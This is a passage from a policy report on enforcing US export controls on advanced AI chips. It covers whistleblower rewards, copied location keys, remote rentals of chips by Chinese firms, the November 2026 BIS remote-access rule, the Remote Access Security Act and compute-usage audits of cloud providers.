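It would be safer for Nvidia to keep the keys, an independent auditor to run the landmarks and BIS to keep the owners' names. Even a complete second network of landmarks would cost another $12.5 million a year at Avellar and Grunewald's highest estimate. That is less than 3% of the budget the administration has requested for BIS, and chipmakers might pay for it. Keeping the records separate in practice would be harder. If the auditor copied its list of chips from Nvidia without checking it, an error in Nvidia's list would affect both records again.

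### Rewards for whistleblowers

An employee can report a scheme that has left no trace in either record. Singapore's investigation of Aperia began with an anonymous tip. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that thousands of replica servers were staged, which would be hard to hide from everyone who worked at the site.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate passed in May 2026, would pay for such information. According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, people who gave BIS original information that led to a successful case could receive 10% to 30% of the fines it collected. BIS would have 120 days after enactment to open a secure website for tips. It would have to begin a formal investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible tip and update the whistleblower every 30 days. The bill would also protect whistleblowers' identities and forbid employers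 from firing or harassing them. It still needed House approval when it left the Senate.

An informant could receive between $2.2 million and $6.5 million if BIS imposed the maximum civil fine of twice the sale price on a deal like Hao Global's $10.8 million purchase and collected all of it. A fund financed by fines would pay the reward, so the main cost to BIS would be investigating tips, including the bad ones.

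But a shell company that has closed won't pay a fine, so there may be no reward for exposing one. American protection against dismissal might also do little for an engineer in Johor. A small guaranteed payment for information that led inspectors to smuggled chips might work better there, although the government would have to fund it from something other than fines.

### Copied keys

Most of the failures above leave a gap in the records, but a copied key can produce records that match. If a decoy in Johor uses the copied key to sign for a chip in Shenzhen, more frequent location checks would only add false matches.

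Random inspections could expose the decoy, though BIS could inspect only a small sample. Inspectors would also find unenrolled chips if they checked the whole building and not only the chips on their list.

### Governments that won't cooperate

A host government could refuse entry to inspectors, forbid companies to send their customers' names to Washington and block chips from connecting to landmark servers. It might do so to protect smugglers, or because it objects to American officials supervising its companies.

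China itself is the hardest case. The licences for H200s require the buyer to document later users and prevent unauthorised remote access, but Tang and Tran think checking this inside China would be very difficult. Location checks don't help, because these chips are allowed to be in China. A chip that moved from an approved company to a military laboratory in the same city could keep passing location checks while the registry still listed the approved company. Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s, according to Eastland, but that doesn't help BIS track those already delivered.

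Elsewhere, BIS can threaten to cut off supplies. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that BIS will monitor countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower export-control status. These threats might persuade a government that wants more data centres to act against evasion. The restrictions would also hurt honest companies there, and might encourage some to buy Chinese chips instead.

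### Renting chips from abroad

A restricted company can use chips remotely without anyone falsifying a record. If a Chinese company rents the Johor firm's server over the internet, the firm still owns the chips and they are still in Johor. Both records are accurate, but neither mentions the Chinese company.

Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli* relays a Wall Street Journal investigation of INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that reportedly gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips by renting servers in Indonesia. The deal was reportedly worth about $100 million, and the Indonesian operator bought the chips only after it found its Chinese customer. A transfer report could have correctly named the operator as the buyer, and the chips could have passed every location check in Indonesia.

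Telepolis also relays claims that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their Qwen and Doubao models on Nvidia chips in rented South-East Asian data centres. ServerNews' *Безоблачно* reports that ByteDance had earlier rented advanced Nvidia chips from the American company Oracle, an arrangement that became known in 2024. More recently, the Trump administration alleged that another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, was using Nvidia chips in East Asian data centres (NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*).

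Rentals like these weren't necessarily illegal. BIS had advised that a company providing computing power wasn't exporting anything, because it sent the customer no goods, software or technology. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) says cloud companies had relied on this understanding for nearly twenty years.

### What the November rule covers

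Under the November 2026 rule, data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies need a licence only for large rentals, with the threshold set at 12 million units of total processing performance. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that this equals 758 H100s, or five racks of Nvidia's newer GB200 system. INF Tech reportedly had access to 32 such racks, almost seven times the threshold.

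Data centres that share workloads count together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing its chips between two linked buildings. Operators already serving Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS.

The rule also treats a change of customers as a transfer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a data centre makes an "in-country transfer" when it begins a prohibited rental, even if it took no part in importing the chips. An ordinary transfer report would not record this change, because no chip has moved or changed owner. BIS could fill this gap by requiring a new filing whenever a large customer starts or stops using the chips.

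BIS also relies on a 2023 rule, which it now interprets as covering any data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power. Nvidia says it won't sell to companies that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms, according to NDTV Profit. That limit is much looser than BIS's new threshold for a big operator. A company with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese customers and stay within Nvidia's limit, but that would be more than six times what BIS allows without a licence.

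The new rule doesn't cover chips inside the United States, because nobody has exported them. It therefore wouldn't apply to ByteDance's rental from Oracle if those chips were in the United States. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the legal authority for all of the rule, since BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access.

### The Remote Access Security Act

That bill, the Remote Access Security Act, isn't law. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, but NDTV Profit reported in mid-November that the Senate hadn't passed it.

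The U.S. Congress's *Remote Access Security Act* would let the government control remote access under the 2018 export-control law. The Act defines remote access as a foreign person using a controlled item over a network from a different location, where the Commerce Secretary has determined that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The definition doesn't require the chip to be abroad, so BIS could use the Act to regulate Chinese rentals of chips in American data centres. BIS would still have to write the rules, because the Act wouldn't ban any rental by itself.

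Another bill may grant similar powers. Eastland reports that the AI Overwatch Act, which congressional leaders have agreed to include in the annual defence bill, has provisions against Chinese AI companies using chips in overseas data centres. Senator Dave McCormick, who backed that language, also introduced the Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act. It won't be clear how closely the two texts match until negotiators release the final bill.

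### Finding out who uses the chips

To detect rentals, BIS needs information about the data centre's customers. The November rule makes chip sellers ask how the data centre checks those customers. If the data centre won't answer, BIS will presume that the seller knew about a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before the sale, according to National Law Review.

Avellar and Grunewald describe a thorough customer check for high-risk sales. The seller would collect the customer's registration number, owners, directors, intended use and data-centre addresses, then compare the names with five American lists of restricted parties. Software can do much of the comparison, but it depends on complete data. Sellers who all used the same software would share its gaps, so a front company missing from its database could pass all of their checks.

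Customer checks take place before the sale, and a data centre can take on a new customer the next day. Avellar and Grunewald therefore also propose compute-provisioning audits, in which a cloud company reports how much computing each large customer has used. The basic formula is:

computing used = peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds in use × number of chips

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If a customer uses 1,000 of them for 30 days at 40% of their peak speed, the total is:

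10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 1,000 ≈ 10^24 operations

The auditor would compare the company's logs with its bills. A thousand chips running for 30 days should produce 720,000 chip-hours. If the company billed for 900,000, the auditor would ask who had used the other 180,000.

Auditors would also need to know how many chips each customer could use at once to apply the November rule. The threshold applies to available computing power, so a Chinese company with access to 1,000 H100s would exceed it even if the chips sat idle.

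Avellar and Grunewald rate these audits "medium" for effectiveness, the same as customer checks. They judged costs qualitatively and give no cost figure for either, but the audits would be more intrusive. Cloud companies would send usage reports to BIS or its auditors twice a year. They would also have to share some information with one another, because a customer could use several companies and stay below the threshold at each.

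Tang and Tran report that if a customer could split its work among about ten clusters, regulators might have to lower their threshold tenfold to detect it. That would bring more universities and start-ups under surveillance. Matching accounts across companies might also require data on payments and usage patterns. Some of the experts they consulted thought a well-chosen threshold could still spare ordinary customers, because training a leading model takes far more computing power than most research does.

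The audits also share a weakness, because the cloud company supplies both the logs and the bills. If the electricity supplier provided power figures like those Malaysia plans to collect, they could reveal that a company had reported busy chips as idle, but not who had used the chips. To check who had used them, an auditor could compare the customer list with payments into the company's bank account.
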